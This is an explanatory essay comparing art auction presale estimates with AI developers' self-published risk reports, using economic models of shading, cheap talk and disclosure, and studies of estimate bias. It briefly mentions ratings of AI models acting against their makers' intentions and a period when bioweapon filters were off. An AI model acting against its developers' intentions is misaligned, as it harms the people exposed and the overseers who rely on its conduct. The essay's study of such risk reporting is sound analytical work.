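# When the Forecaster Profits from the Forecast: Auction Estimates and AI Risk Reports

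## What presale estimates and AI risk reports have in common

A presale estimate is the low and high price that an auction house publishes for an object before the sale. An AI risk report is an AI developer's assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own models. In both cases, the firm that makes the forecast profits from what readers do after seeing it. Art auctions have left a long record of such forecasts. *Biased Auctioneers* (Aubry, Kräussl and colleagues, 2023) uses data on 1.2 million painting lots offered between 2008 and 2015, nearly all with a published estimate that can be compared with the result. Risk reports are new and have almost no record. How much we can learn about them from auctions depends on how similar the two kinds of forecast are.

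### One lot from consignment to sale

On 19 November 2026 Christie's in New York offered Andy Warhol's *Campbell's Soup Can (Turkey Noodle)*, a hand-painted work of 1962 from the collection of Antonio Homem Sonnabend, a gallery director who had died earlier that year. An owner who gives a work to an auction house to sell is called a consignor, and the work is called a lot. The house usually acts as the seller's agent, as Christie's does under its *New York Conditions of Sale* (2026), rather than buying the lot itself. Its specialists consider the work's condition, rarity, quality and ownership history, along with recent auction prices for similar things, and publish a range for the price they expect it to fetch. *Christie's tepid 21st-century sale caps week of blockbuster auctions in New York* (Tully, 2026) gives the range for the soup can as $6m to $8m.

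The seller and the house also agree on a reserve price, the confidential minimum below which the lot will not sell. Christie's does not let the reserve exceed the low estimate unless an outside party has promised in advance to buy the lot for more than the low estimate. That promised bid then becomes the reserve. Sellers typically set the reserve slightly below the low estimate, according to Aubry and colleagues, so anyone who changes the estimate tends to change the reserve too.

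Bidding generally opens below the low estimate and rises in steps. Until it reaches the reserve, the auctioneer may bid on the seller's behalf without saying so. The hammer price is the last bid the auctioneer accepts, which for the soup can was $7.3m, well inside the range. The buyer also pays Christie's a premium of 27% on the first $1.5m, 22% on the part between $1.5m and $8m, and 15% on anything above that. On this lot the premium was $405,000 plus $1,276,000, or about $1.68m, which brought the buyer's total to just under $9m before tax. The seller pays the house a commission as well.

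Some lots are "bought in", meaning they go unsold and stay with their owner. This happened in May 2025 to *Grande tête mince*, a painted bronze bust by Alberto Giacometti that Sotheby's offered with an estimate above $70m. Bidding opened at $59m, according to The Value's *US$70m Giacometti bust, this season's top lot, fails to sell at Sotheby's*, and the auctioneer tried to raise it with "chandelier bids", which are bids made on the seller's behalf. Bidding stalled at $64.25m. The auctioneer then announced that the bust had not met its reserve, as the dealer Rehs (2025) recounts. Nobody had guaranteed the seller a minimum price, Porterfield noted in *$70m Giacometti bombs at patchy Sotheby's Modern art auction* (2025), so the seller received nothing that night, and Sotheby's earned no buyer's premium.

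### Why a house might aim high, or low

A high estimate can win an auction house business, because owners of great collections can choose between rival houses, and the one that names the bigger number looks like the better agent. In *A spate of auction records can't conceal a soft market*, Brady (2026) gives the example of the Blaquier-Arrieta collection, twelve paintings that Sotheby's sold in November 2026 after what Brady believes was a contest with Christie's. The art adviser Todd Levin told Brady that houses now secure such collections by guaranteeing the seller a total and then dividing it among the individual works. Sotheby's estimated the twelve paintings at $450m, but the hammer prices added up to $358m, a fifth less. Sotheby's or its outside backers had money at risk on those figures, but that did not keep the estimates down, because the guarantee was itself the offer that won the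 collection. One disappointing evening is still weak evidence that Sotheby's deliberately set the estimate too high, since the stock market was unsettled that week and a restitution claim had affected the most expensive picture until the day before the sale.

A low estimate also has advantages, because it draws bidders who would otherwise have stayed away, and competition among them can push the price far above the range. In the same week, Christie's sold *La Barque*, a Monet measuring 2¾ by 3½ inches, for nearly $7m against an estimate of $300,000 to $500,000. More than 20 bidders competed for it, Artdaily reported in *Christie's New York Marquee Week Live sales total $967.2 million* (2026). Christie's may have set the range low on purpose, or its specialists may have had few sales of miniature Monets to go by.

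The low estimate also caps the reserve, and the house and the seller can prefer different reserves. Suppose the best bid for the Warhol had been $5.5m. With a reserve of $5m, the painting would have sold and Christie's would have collected a premium of $1,285,000. If the reserve had been $6m, Christie's would have collected nothing, but the seller would have kept the painting and could have tried to sell it again. A house therefore has reason to persuade the seller to accept a lower reserve, and a modest estimate helps it do so.

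These motives can affect the same lot at different times. A high estimate helps the auction house before the consignor signs, and a low one helps it afterwards. Nobody can tell from the incentives alone whether an estimate is too high or too low, which is partly why the evidence on art estimates is mixed.

### A developer rating its own models

AI developers have begun to publish forecasts from a similar position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a trial report in October 2025. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in February, and another in August. In the August report, the company raised its rating for misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its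 makers' intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such a rating affects whether a developer can defend releasing a model, how regulators treat the company, whether cautious customers sign contracts, and what investors will pay for shares. The share price is a current concern for Anthropic, which, as Brady mentions, floated on the stock market on the day Christie's sold the soup can.

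### Shading, honest error and wishful thinking

Shading means reporting an estimate that differs from one's real belief because the difference pays. The payment comes from an outside stake, which is whatever the forecaster gains or loses from how others act on the forecast, apart from any reward for accuracy. Write *b* for the forecaster's belief and *r* for the published figure. Let *A*(*r*) be the reward the forecaster expects for accuracy, given that belief, and *S*(*r*) the outside stake. The forecaster does best by choosing the *r* that makes *A*(*r*) + *S*(*r*) as large as possible. A reporting rule is incentive-compatible when stating one's real belief is the most profitable report, which requires that for every other figure *r*

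*A*(*b*) − *A*(*r*) ≥ *S*(*r*) − *S*(*b*).

In words, the accuracy reward lost by moving away from the truth must be at least as large as the outside gain from moving.

An invented example shows how the condition can fail. A house believes a painting will fetch $5m. It has a 40% chance of winning the consignment with an honest estimate and a 60% chance with an estimate of $6m. The inflated estimate also raises the reserve, which increases the chance that the lot goes unsold from 10% to 30%. At Christie's rates, the premium on a $5m sale is $1,175,000. The house's expected premium is therefore $423,000 with the honest estimate (0.4 × 0.9 × $1,175,000) and $493,500 with the inflated one (0.6 × 0.7 × $1,175,000). The risk of an unsold lot penalizes inaccuracy, but not enough to make the honest estimate more profitable. The honest estimate would earn more if the inflated one raised that risk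 above 40%.

An estimate can also be wrong without any shading. Aubry and colleagues distinguish conscious, strategic bias from unconscious, behavioural bias, and both from the one-off errors that any valuer makes. One-off errors fall on either side of the truth and cancel out over many lots, but wishful thinking does not. A specialist who has spent months courting a collection may sincerely come to overvalue it. The published estimate then matches the specialist's belief, so it isn't shaded, but the belief itself has drifted towards the more profitable figure. This drift looks the same as deliberate shading in a table of estimates and prices. For instance, when houses are slow to cut estimates for an artist whose prices have fallen, the cause may be a habit of mind or a reluctance to advertise a falling market.

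The remedy depends on whether the forecaster is shading the number deliberately or believes it. A penalty for misses can make deliberate shading unprofitable, but it may do little to correct a forecaster who believes the number. That forecaster probably has more to learn from a record of past misses or from someone else's opinion.

Risk reports raise the same difficulty with far less data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic downgraded a safety rating it had given itself in February, after finding that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. A security commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company had not noticed the gap earlier. If so, the February rating was an honest error, and the company's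 decision to publish the correction supports this reading. But a company that hopes for a good answer may also search less hard for a bad one. An outsider with only the two ratings could not tell these explanations apart, or rule out that the company had shaded the February rating.

### Where the parallel holds and where it breaks

An auction house and an AI developer each know more than their readers about what they are assessing, and each usually earns more if a transaction goes ahead. Each competes with a handful of rivals for the same clients. Both also publish their assessments in a form that makes it hard to show later that they were wrong. Christie's defines an estimate as the range within which it believes a lot may sell, but states in the same document that nobody may rely on an estimate as a prediction of the price. An AI risk rating of "very low" has no number attached, so a reader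 cannot tell what outcome would prove it wrong.

Presale estimates and AI risk reports differ most in timing. On 30 September, Shaw reported in *$450m Impressionist collection* (2026) that Sotheby's expected $180m for a Van Gogh landscape of flowering chestnut trees, the most expensive of the Blaquier-Arrieta pictures. Bailey (2026) reports in *Van Gogh's record-breaking 'Blossoming Chestnut Trees'* that bidding opened at $135m on 18 November, three people competed, and the hammer fell at $165m in under four minutes. Seven weeks after the estimate was published, anyone could see that it had been $15m too high. A sale is an imperfect test, since the estimate may sway the bidders and an unsold lot yields no price, but a large auction house faces dozens of such tests in an evening.

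A catastrophe may happen once or never. Suppose one developer's models carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and another's carry 5%. The safer developer has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one, and the more dangerous developer has a 60% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of which developer was safer, even though one risk is fifty times the other. Smaller events give some information. Axios reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating. An incident can shift a reasonable estimate of the larger risk, but it does not settle the matter the way a hammer price settles an auction estimate.

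Bidders can also check an estimate for themselves. Christie's opens its viewings to the public for free and urges bidders to inspect a lot in person or send a knowledgeable representative. A sceptic can study the canvas, look up what similar pictures fetched, and ignore the estimate. Nobody outside an AI company can inspect a model that the company keeps internal. Anthropic's August report covers one such model, "Model 2", which Anthropic does not plan to release and which is apparently more powerful than its leading model, Mythos. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the document moderately reassuring, presuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Legislators are not much better placed to check. A letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) in the US Congress criticised Anthropic over an incident that had gone undetected for roughly three months, but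 relied on the company's own account for the timing.

The losses fall on different people, too. When the Giacometti bust failed to sell, its owner was left with it and Sotheby's earned no fee. A buyer who trusts an inflated estimate overpays. All of them chose to take part, and a seller can insist on a guarantee, while a bidder can stop bidding. An AI catastrophe could harm people who never used the model, read the risk report or had a say in the release. A disappointed consignor can take the next collection to a rival, which gives auction houses some commercial reason to keep their estimates sound. Most of the people exposed to an AI developer's mistake aren't its customers, so they can't put that pressure on it.

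The available remedies are of three kinds, and each depends on something that one of these differences weakens. Scoring rewards or penalises forecasters according to how well their forecasts match what happens, so it needs outcomes to score. With outside estimates, a person or body that the developer does not employ makes or checks the forecast, which requires access to the model and some independence from whoever pays. Legal liability makes a firm responsible for harm that results from a misleading forecast, but it deters shading only if the injured can prove their case and the firm can afford to pay them.

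## When a forecaster gains by shading the forecast

*A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) compares what happens when a seller reports all of its private information, none of it, only the good news, a rough summary, or a version blurred with random noise. In the paper's model, full reporting gives the highest expected price in each of the auction forms it covers, including the ascending auction that art houses use. Economists call the reason the linkage principle, which a small auction can illustrate.

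### An auction in which honesty pays

Suppose a painting is worth $100,000 if it is genuine and nothing if it is a copy, and the two are equally likely. Two dealers want it for resale. Each has a private opinion about whether it is genuine, and each opinion is right three times in four, independently of the other. The auction house has tested the paint and knows the truth.

If the house keeps the result to itself, the dealers have to guard against the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the lot. Milgrom and Weber show that a bidder should stop at what the lot would be worth if the rival held the same opinion. When both dealers think the painting genuine, the odds are nine to one that they are right (0.75² against 0.25²), so a hopeful dealer stops at $90,000. By the same reasoning, a doubtful dealer stops at $10,000. The bidding ends when the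 first dealer drops out, so the price is $90,000 if both are hopeful, which happens 31.25% of the time, and $10,000 otherwise. The average price is therefore $35,000, although the painting is worth $50,000 on average.

The missing $15,000 goes to the dealers, who profit only when they disagree. The painting is then worth $50,000 on average, and the hopeful dealer buys it for $10,000, the price at which the doubtful one stopped bidding. If the house publishes its test, neither dealer has a private opinion to profit from, and both will bid $100,000 for a genuine painting and nothing for a copy.

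| The painting is | Average price if the house is silent | Price if the house publishes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | $55,000 | $100,000 |
| A copy | $15,000 | $0 |
| Average | $35,000 | $50,000 |

In general, a bidder profits from a favourable opinion that the price does not fully reflect, so anything that ties the price more closely to the winner's opinion reduces that profit and raises the seller's revenue. A published estimate does this because when the winner's opinion is high, the house's estimate is probably high too, which leads the rival to bid more and makes the winner pay more. The seller's gain shrinks quickly if the house knows less. If the house's opinion were also right only three times in four, publishing it would raise the average price from $35,000 to about $36,600.

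### What the result needs

The theorem assumes that the house's information is related to what the bidders know. Milgrom and Weber call this affiliation, which roughly means that a high estimate from one party makes high estimates from the others more likely. Someone who wants a portrait of a grandmother and will never resell it learns nothing useful from an estimate, but most expensive art has a resale value, so the assumption is probably safe there. Bad news also drives some bidders away, but Milgrom and Weber's result still holds if the seller adjusts the reserve price to the news so that the same bidders take part.

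A harder requirement is that the house fixes its policy in advance and that bidders believe it. Publishing pays on average, but not for every lot. A house that discovers a painting is a copy gets nothing if it admits this, but could get $100,000 if it called the painting genuine and the dealers believed it. Dealers who see this temptation will ignore what the house tells them, and the average price falls back to $35,000, so the house itself loses by being unable to bind itself. Milgrom and Weber assume that the seller's statements are credible. In a footnote they suggest that a remedy for buyers who relied on a false statement, or an auction house's concern for its reputation, could make them credible. Christie's tells bidders that they may not rely on an estimate as a prediction of the price, so the credibility of presale estimates has to depend mostly on reputation.

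*On Seller Estimates and Buyer Returns* (Gershkov and Toxvaerd, 2006) applies the linkage principle to art and relies on the same conditions. It assumes that the auctioneer can commit to a policy beforehand and that the auctioneer's information, if imperfect, is affiliated with the bidders' information. In the model, bidders rationally pay more when the estimate is higher. This is one side of a dispute over whether art buyers are fooled.

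Competition for sellers is a separate problem, which is why Aubry and colleagues state the honesty result for "a monopolistic auctioneer." Suppose the house in the example keeps 20% of the price. It earns $10,000 on an average painting if its estimates are honest and dealers believe them, but $7,000 if it inflates them and dealers learn to ignore them. Inflated estimates win more consignments, though. At the earlier example's odds of 40% for an honest estimate and 60% for an inflated one, the honest house expects $4,000 per painting it competes for, and the inflating house expects $4,200. Inflating is more profitable even though it deceives no bidder. The owners who believed the inflated estimate receive less, because their paintings sell for $15,000 less on average.

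The conditions under which honesty pays fit an AI developer less well than an auction house. In the example, the extra revenue came from the profits of two dealers who bid against each other using private opinions. A developer's customers do not bid against each other for a single copy of a model, so a developer that publishes its risk estimate has no such profits to capture. Honesty may still benefit the developer in some other way, but the linkage principle gives no reason to expect that.

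### When words cost nothing

The opposite case is a forecaster who cannot commit to anything and faces no direct penalty for what they say. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They want somewhat different actions, and both know it.

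Suppose a developer knows its model's risk, which lies on a scale from 0 to 1. Before hearing from the developer, a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants to be as strict as the risk warrants, but the developer wants the regulator to act as if the risk were 0.1 lower. Each party's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between how strict the regulator is and how strict that party wants it to be.

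Exact figures cannot stay informative in this setting. If the regulator took them at face value, a developer with a true risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. The regulator would learn to add 0.1 to every figure, the developer would then report 0.3, and so on until the figures meant nothing. Coarse words such as "high" and "low" are more likely to stay informative, because switching from "high" to "low" changes the regulator's response by more than a developer whose risk is truly high wants.

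Let *c* be the value that divides "low" from "high". A regulator who hears "low" acts on the middle of the range from 0 to *c*, which is *c*/2. One who hears "high" acts on (*c* + 1)/2. A developer whose risk is exactly *c* would like a response of *c* − 0.1, and the two words can hold their meaning only if that developer finds them equally good:

(*c* − 0.1) − *c*/2 = (*c* + 1)/2 − (*c* − 0.1).

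The solution is *c* = 0.7. "Low" therefore covers true values from 0 to 0.7, and the regulator responds with 0.35. "High" covers the rest, and the regulator responds with 0.85. A developer whose true value is 0.7 would like a response of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from each of these responses.

The developer cannot add a third word in this example. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Dean (2017), shows that each range must be narrower than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would need widths of about 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, which is impossible because a width cannot be negative. Three words require a bias below one twelfth, and two require a bias below one quarter. The dividing line between two words is 0.5 + 2*b*, where *b* is the bias, so at a bias of one quarter "low" covers the whole scale and conveys no information. Even with a smaller bias, it is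 always possible for communication to fail completely, with the developer talking at random and the regulator not listening. Crawford and Sobel's general theorem is correct, but their proof contained an error, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

The effect of a bias depends on its size relative to the range of risks that readers think possible. Suppose readers are sure the risk lies between 0 and 4%. If a developer wants them to act as if the risk were more than one percentage point lower than it is, the developer can tell them nothing about where in that range it lies. A modest outside stake can therefore make a forecast uninformative when the whole dispute is about small probabilities.

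The regulator in this model is right on average, since 0.35 is the correct response to the typical developer that calls its risk "low". But it can't tell a developer at 0.05 from one at 0.65, because both use the same word, so it treats them the same. The two-word report removes about 63% of the regulator's uncertainty, measured by the average squared error. The vagueness also hurts the developer and, as in the auction, the harm comes from being unable to commit. If the developer could bind itself to reporting exact figures, its average loss would fall by about three quarters, even though the regulator would then always be 0.1 stricter than the developer wants.

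Anthropic's "very low" and "low" ratings for misalignment risk are consistent with this model but do not prove it. A forecaster with nothing to gain may also say "low" because it does not know whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in fifty. Outsiders rarely have the evidence needed to distinguish these explanations. Strategic vagueness would be more plausible if the developer's staff used finer estimates internally than the company published, or if the published wording became vaguer when more money depended on it. Coarse internal estimates would suggest that the developer was just uncertain.

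### How readers should take silence

In both models so far, the forecaster can lie. Some claims are harder to fake, such as a laboratory report on a painting's pigments or a safety test that an outsider can repeat. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, distinguishes the cheap-talk approach from another that began with Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Grossman's paper, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, is about sellers who know how good their products are. The conclusion is that, under the right conditions, nearly everyone discloses without being forced to.

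Imagine five developers whose models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a test of dangerous behaviour, with 5 the worst. Each can publish its score for free, and anyone can verify a published score. If all five stayed silent, readers would assume an average score of 3, so the developers with 1 and 2 would do better to publish. Readers would then know that the silent ones averaged 4, so the developer with 3 would publish too. That would leave an average of 4.5, so the developer with 4 would also publish. Readers could then infer that the one silent developer had scored 5. Economists call this process unravelling. It also explains why a policy of reporting only good news does not help a seller in Milgrom and Weber's auction, since bidders who know the policy treat no report as a bad sign.

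Every step depends on readers assuming the worst about those who say nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which senders held private information and receivers acted on what the senders chose to reveal. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough about what they had not been told. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

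A little too much trust can stop the unravelling early. If readers in the example treated silence as a score of 3.5, the developers with 4 and 5 would both keep quiet, and readers would underestimate the pair by a full point on average. Regulators and insurers may well be more suspicious of silence than participants in an experiment, but readers of catastrophic risk reports mostly lack the feedback that corrected the receivers. A bidder who trusted a silent auction house can discover the mistake when the painting is resold or examined, while readers who trusted a silent developer may not find out for years.

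Readers also cannot always tell whether a silent developer had anything to disclose. A developer that has not run a test has no result to hide, but in the example it would look the same as the developer with a score of 5. If readers punish both equally, a developer has a reason to run the test, but if they excuse silence as ignorance, it has a reason not to. Anthropic apparently failed to notice the gap in its bioweapon filters, which suggests that some developers really are unaware of problems they don't report, so readers cannot assume that every omission is concealment.

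A risk report usually mixes claims that can be verified with claims that can't. An outsider with access could check a test score, but nobody can check a rating of "low" in the same way. Unravelling might lead to disclosure of the scores and still leave the overall rating as cheap talk. Other claims fall in between, because the speaker can make a false statement but would be worse off for doing so. These claims can convey more information than cheap talk does. A penalty for missed forecasts or a lawsuit over a misleading one would discourage false statements in this way, though the speaker's outside stake would still encourage them.

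### Repeated sales and a single release

Reputation can deter false statements even without courts or formal penalties. Klein and Leffler (1981) modeled this for product quality in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. As Rasmusen (1989) summarizes the mechanism in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers keep quality high because they expect future prices to exceed their costs and want to protect those profits. A firm that barely covers its costs has no future profit to protect, so competition that reduces profit margins can weaken the incentive to be honest.

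The same reasoning applies to a forecast. Let *G* be what a house gains once by shading, *π* the extra profit it earns each season from being trusted, and *δ* the value today of a dollar next season. Let *q* be the chance that readers discover the shading, and *T* the number of seasons before they do. Honesty pays if

*G* ≤ *q* × *δ*<sup>*T*</sup> × *π* / (1 − *δ*).

Suppose shading would bring in $1m at once, trust is worth $200,000 a season, and the discount factor *δ* is 0.9. If clients are certain to notice by next season and never come back, the house would lose $1.8m in present value, so it does better to be honest. Shading pays if the chance that they notice by then is below about 56%. It also pays if they are certain to notice but take seven seasons, because the loss is then worth only about $957,000 today.

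A large auction house does fairly well on this test, since it holds sales all year and anyone can compare its estimates with the hammer prices. But bidders benefit from accurate estimates, while an owner may care more about which house got the highest price for a neighbour's collection. A house can damage its reputation with one group while improving it with the other, so frequent sales do not guarantee honest estimates.

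AI developers also publish repeatedly, and readers can compare some of the smaller claims in their reports with later incidents. A developer that wants readers to trust its next report has a reason to get those claims right and to correct any errors. Readers who punish every correction weaken that reason, because the developer then loses trust by admitting an error that nobody else had found.

The discipline is much weaker for one large release that nobody can undo. The gain from going ahead may exceed many years of ordinary profit, which raises *G*. If the release gives the developer a commanding lead, customers may have to keep buying from it even if they distrust it, which lowers *π*. Discovery of the shading is also slow and uncertain, because catastrophes are rare.

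A catastrophe could ruin an AI developer whether or not the developer had shaded its forecast. Reputation encourages honest forecasts only when a shaded forecast would hurt the forecaster more than an honest one. The prospect of ruin either way gives the developer a reason to make its model safer, but little reason to report the remaining risk accurately.

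## How biased art auction estimates are

An auction house can gain from a high estimate before the consignor signs and from a low one afterwards, so only sales records can show which way estimates err. Economists have compared estimates with prices since the 1980s, but for much of that time they disagreed even about the direction of the error, largely because they treated unsold lots differently.

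### The standard test and its missing lots

The standard test takes the midpoint of the published range as the house's forecast and asks whether hammer prices match it on average. Researchers usually fit a line through the results,

*P* = *α* + *βE*,

where *P* is the hammer price and *E* is the midpoint. Unbiased estimates would give *α* = 0 and *β* = 1. If *α* is zero and *β* is 1.1, prices run 10% above the estimates. Many studies use the logarithms of both figures, so that a 10% error counts the same on a $5,000 drawing as on a $5m painting.

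The midpoint leaves out the width of the estimate range, but this loses little information because specialists seem to pick from standard brackets, however sure they are of the price. In the data that Aubry and colleagues used, Christie's offered 177 lots in the United States with a low estimate of $100,000, and 175 of them had a high estimate of $150,000.

Unsold lots are a bigger problem because they have no sale price. Suppose an auction house offers ten paintings, each with an estimate of $80,000 to $120,000 and a secret reserve of $75,000. The table shows the most that anyone would bid for each.

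| | Best bids ($ thousand) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Three unsold paintings | 50, 60, 70 | 60 |
| Seven sold paintings | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 150, 170 | 117 |
| All ten | | 100 |

The average best bid across all ten paintings equals the midpoint, so the estimates are unbiased. A researcher with data on only the sold lots sees an average of $117,000 and concludes that prices run 17% above the estimates.

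Leaving out unsold lots can even hide estimates that are too high. If every bidder would pay $15,000 less, the average best bid would be $85,000, well below the midpoint. Four paintings would go unsold, but the other six would sell for about $108,000 on average, so the estimates would still look too low.

Researchers either assume a price for each unsold lot or apply a statistical selection correction. Aubry and colleagues assume 75% of the low estimate, which is $60,000 in this example and happens to give the right average. Using the $75,000 reserve instead would raise the average to $104,500 and make the estimates look slightly low. A selection correction estimates how likely each lot was to sell, based on its characteristics, then uses the link between that likelihood and the prices of sold lots to infer what the unsold ones would have fetched. Both methods rely on guesses about bids that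 nobody recorded. Since auctioneers may bid for the seller up to the reserve, even the last figure called on an unsold lot may not have come from a buyer.

### Counting the unsold lots

Ashenfelter gave an early, favourable assessment of auction houses in 1989, writing that "auctioneers do seem to provide genuine expertise in predicting prices". Bauwens and Ginsburgh (2000) quote this remark in *Art experts and auctions* but reach a less favourable view. Ekelund, Ressler and Watson (1998) found that houses tended to underestimate Latin American art, as Bruno and Nocera note in *Investing in Art*. Ekelund, Jackson and Tollison, in *Are Art Auction Estimates Biased?*, later counted that result among several that had ignored unsold lots.

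Bauwens and Ginsburgh studied 1,621 English silver coffeepots and teapots that Christie's and Sotheby's sold in London between 1976 and 1990. About 46% fetched more than the high estimate and only 13% less than the low one, which looks like heavy underestimation. Their data left out unsold pots, so they inferred the hidden reserve prices from each pot's weight, style, maker and other features, and corrected for the pots that must have gone unsold because they didn't reach their reserves. This correction lowered the slope *β* from 1.17 to 1.05 at Christie's and from 1.20 to 1.14 at Sotheby's.

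On the corrected figures, a pot with an estimate midpoint of £1,500 would fetch about £1,590 at Christie's and £1,640 at Sotheby's. One with a midpoint of £300 would fetch about £330 at Christie's but only £270 at Sotheby's. Sotheby's overestimated silver below about £510 and underestimated silver above it. The remaining bias was small but statistically significant.

Unlike the silver study, McAndrew, Smith and Thompson (2012) had a record of the lots that failed to sell. According to Ekelund and colleagues, they studied 4,174 French Impressionist paintings offered between 1985 and 2001, and inferred what the unsold ones would have fetched from the distribution of prices for the sold ones. They found no bias across all the paintings, but "convincing" evidence of bias when they repeated the analysis on the sold paintings alone. The estimates were the same in both analyses, so the apparent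 bias came from leaving out the unsold paintings. Any finding of underestimation that rests only on sold lots is therefore suspect.

Estimates may still be biased for some kinds of art. Two later studies look at The Eight, a group of American painters including Robert Henri and John Sloan who organised their own exhibition in New York in 1908. Ekelund and colleagues used 557 lots from 1987 to 2008, of which 135 had gone unsold. After correcting for selection, they still found that estimates were about 20% too low for all the paintings, with a further shortfall that grew with a painting's value. Kong (2019), in *Essays on Selling Mechanisms with a Focus on Auctions*, collected 3,923 lots by the same artists from 1987 to 2018 and found a much smaller bias. One of Kong's models suggests that the houses underestimated prices by no more than 3%. In another, the houses overestimated works worth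 less than about $5,600 and underestimated more expensive ones. Kong's data are compatible with a 3% bias, but the confidence interval for *β* runs from 0.91 to 1.38, which also allows much larger errors in either direction.

Kong's raw counts make a 20% underestimate hard to believe:

| Outcome for paintings by The Eight | Share of lots |
|---|---|
| Unsold | 26% |
| Sold below the low estimate | 31% |
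| Sold within the range | 24% |
| Sold above the high estimate | 19% |

More than half of the paintings either failed to sell or sold for less than the low estimate. In both studies, the selection correction raises the expected price above what the sold lots alone would suggest, as if the unsold paintings would have done better against their estimates than the sold ones did. But bidding on the unsold paintings stopped below the low estimate, so a correction should lower the expected price. The 20% figure is therefore probably too high, and the direction of any bias for these artists is uncertain.

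The direction of the apparent bias also depends on which average is used. Among the paintings that sold in Aubry and colleagues' data, the mean ratio of price to midpoint was 1.14, but the median was 0.88. The typical painting sold for 12% less than its midpoint, while a minority that far exceeded their estimates raised the mean above 1. The median matters as well as the mean to a consignor with one painting to sell, because that painting probably won't be one of the minority.

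Kong also questions whether the midpoint is the right benchmark. A specialist might choose the shortest range that has, say, an even chance of containing the price. Hammer prices are not spread evenly around their average, so such a range can be off-centre, and its midpoint can be too high even though nobody has deliberately skewed it. Kong finds that the low estimate should get more weight than the high one in predicting the price. In a similar, earlier analysis of silver, Bauwens and Ginsburgh could not reject equal weights, but the evidence of bias at Christie's disappeared when they let the weights vary. If houses mostly use standard brackets, however, their specialists probably don't choose each range in the way Kong describes.

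### Expensive paintings and foreign salerooms

Even if estimates are about right on average, an auction house could still bias the ones that matter most to it. Mei and Moses (2005), in *Vested Interest and Biased Price Estimates*, reported that estimates for expensive paintings had been consistently too high for 30 years, and attributed this to the houses' interests. An earlier version, *Are Investors Credulous?* (Mei and Moses, 2002), describes the evidence for this finding, a comparison of about 6,100 prices with their estimates from sales between 1973 and 2002.

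On the line that Mei and Moses plot, a painting with an estimate midpoint of $10,000 sold for about 20% more than that, and one with a midpoint of $10m sold for about 5% more. Estimates for expensive paintings were therefore high only relative to those for cheap ones. Mei and Moses argue that the true bias is worse, because their data leave out unsold paintings, on which bidding generally stopped below the low estimate. That is reasonable, and including unsold paintings could well turn the 5% underestimate into an overestimate. But it would also lower the figure for cheap paintings, and we can't tell from the data how far either figure would fall.

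Aubry and colleagues included unsold lots in their analysis of 2015 sales and found almost no difference in bias between cheap and expensive works. Their figures imply that a lot with a midpoint estimate of $10,000 brought about 13% less than that on average, and a lot with a midpoint of $1m about 11% less. These averages use logarithms, which limits the influence of very high prices, and they assume that unsold lots were worth 75% of the low estimate. Auction houses may have changed how they set estimates since the period that Mei and Moses studied, or the earlier pattern may have been limited to New York auctions and to paintings that came up for sale more than once.

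The place of sale also seems to matter. Bruno and Nocera examined 1,975 sales of Italian paintings at 15 auction houses around the world between 1985 and 2006, and only 37% of the prices fell within the estimated range. Estimates made in Italy tended to be too high and those made elsewhere too low, although the Italian estimates were closer to the price on average. This sample also contains only sold lots, but leaving out unsold lots would make estimates look too low everywhere, so it cannot easily explain why the Italian ones looked too high.

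### Predicting the specialists' mistakes

All of these studies test for a bias in one direction. If houses overestimate some artists' work and underestimate others', the errors could cancel out and the test would show no bias. Aubry and colleagues avoided this problem by asking whether anyone could have predicted the errors before the sale, whatever their direction.

The researchers started with 1.2 million painting lots from hundreds of auction houses. They trained a neural network, a program that learns a complicated formula from examples, on nearly a million of these lots from 2008 to 2014. The network learned to predict the hammer price from an image of the painting and its artist, size, materials, date, auction house and place of sale. After removing minor artists and houses, the researchers used the network to value almost 60,000 lots from 2015 that were not in its training data.

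The network's valuations explained 74% of the variation in prices (R-squared), compared with 68% for a conventional regression and more than 90% for the houses' own estimates. The houses' specialists have information that the network lacked, such as a painting's condition and past owners. Their estimates may also look more accurate partly because bidders follow them, which would move prices toward even a poor forecast.

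If a house had used all the available information, the network's cruder valuation would add nothing to its estimate. Aubry and colleagues ranked the 2015 lots by how high the network's valuation was relative to the house's estimate. At the low end of the ranking, more than 45% of the lots went unsold, compared with only about 25% at the high end. Prices averaged at least 18% below the midpoint of the estimate at the low end and slightly above it at the high end, with unsold lots again counted at 75% of the low estimate.

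The researchers then trained a second version of the network to predict the houses' errors directly, and found that past errors helped predict later ones. They ranked artists by how their work had sold relative to its estimates between 2008 and 2014. In 2015, paintings by the bottom quarter sold for an average of about 21% below the midpoint of their estimates, while those by the top quarter sold for roughly the midpoint. Specialists had not fully adjusted, despite having seven years of results to learn from. The researchers found the same persistence when they ranked auction houses, counting each city's branch separately.

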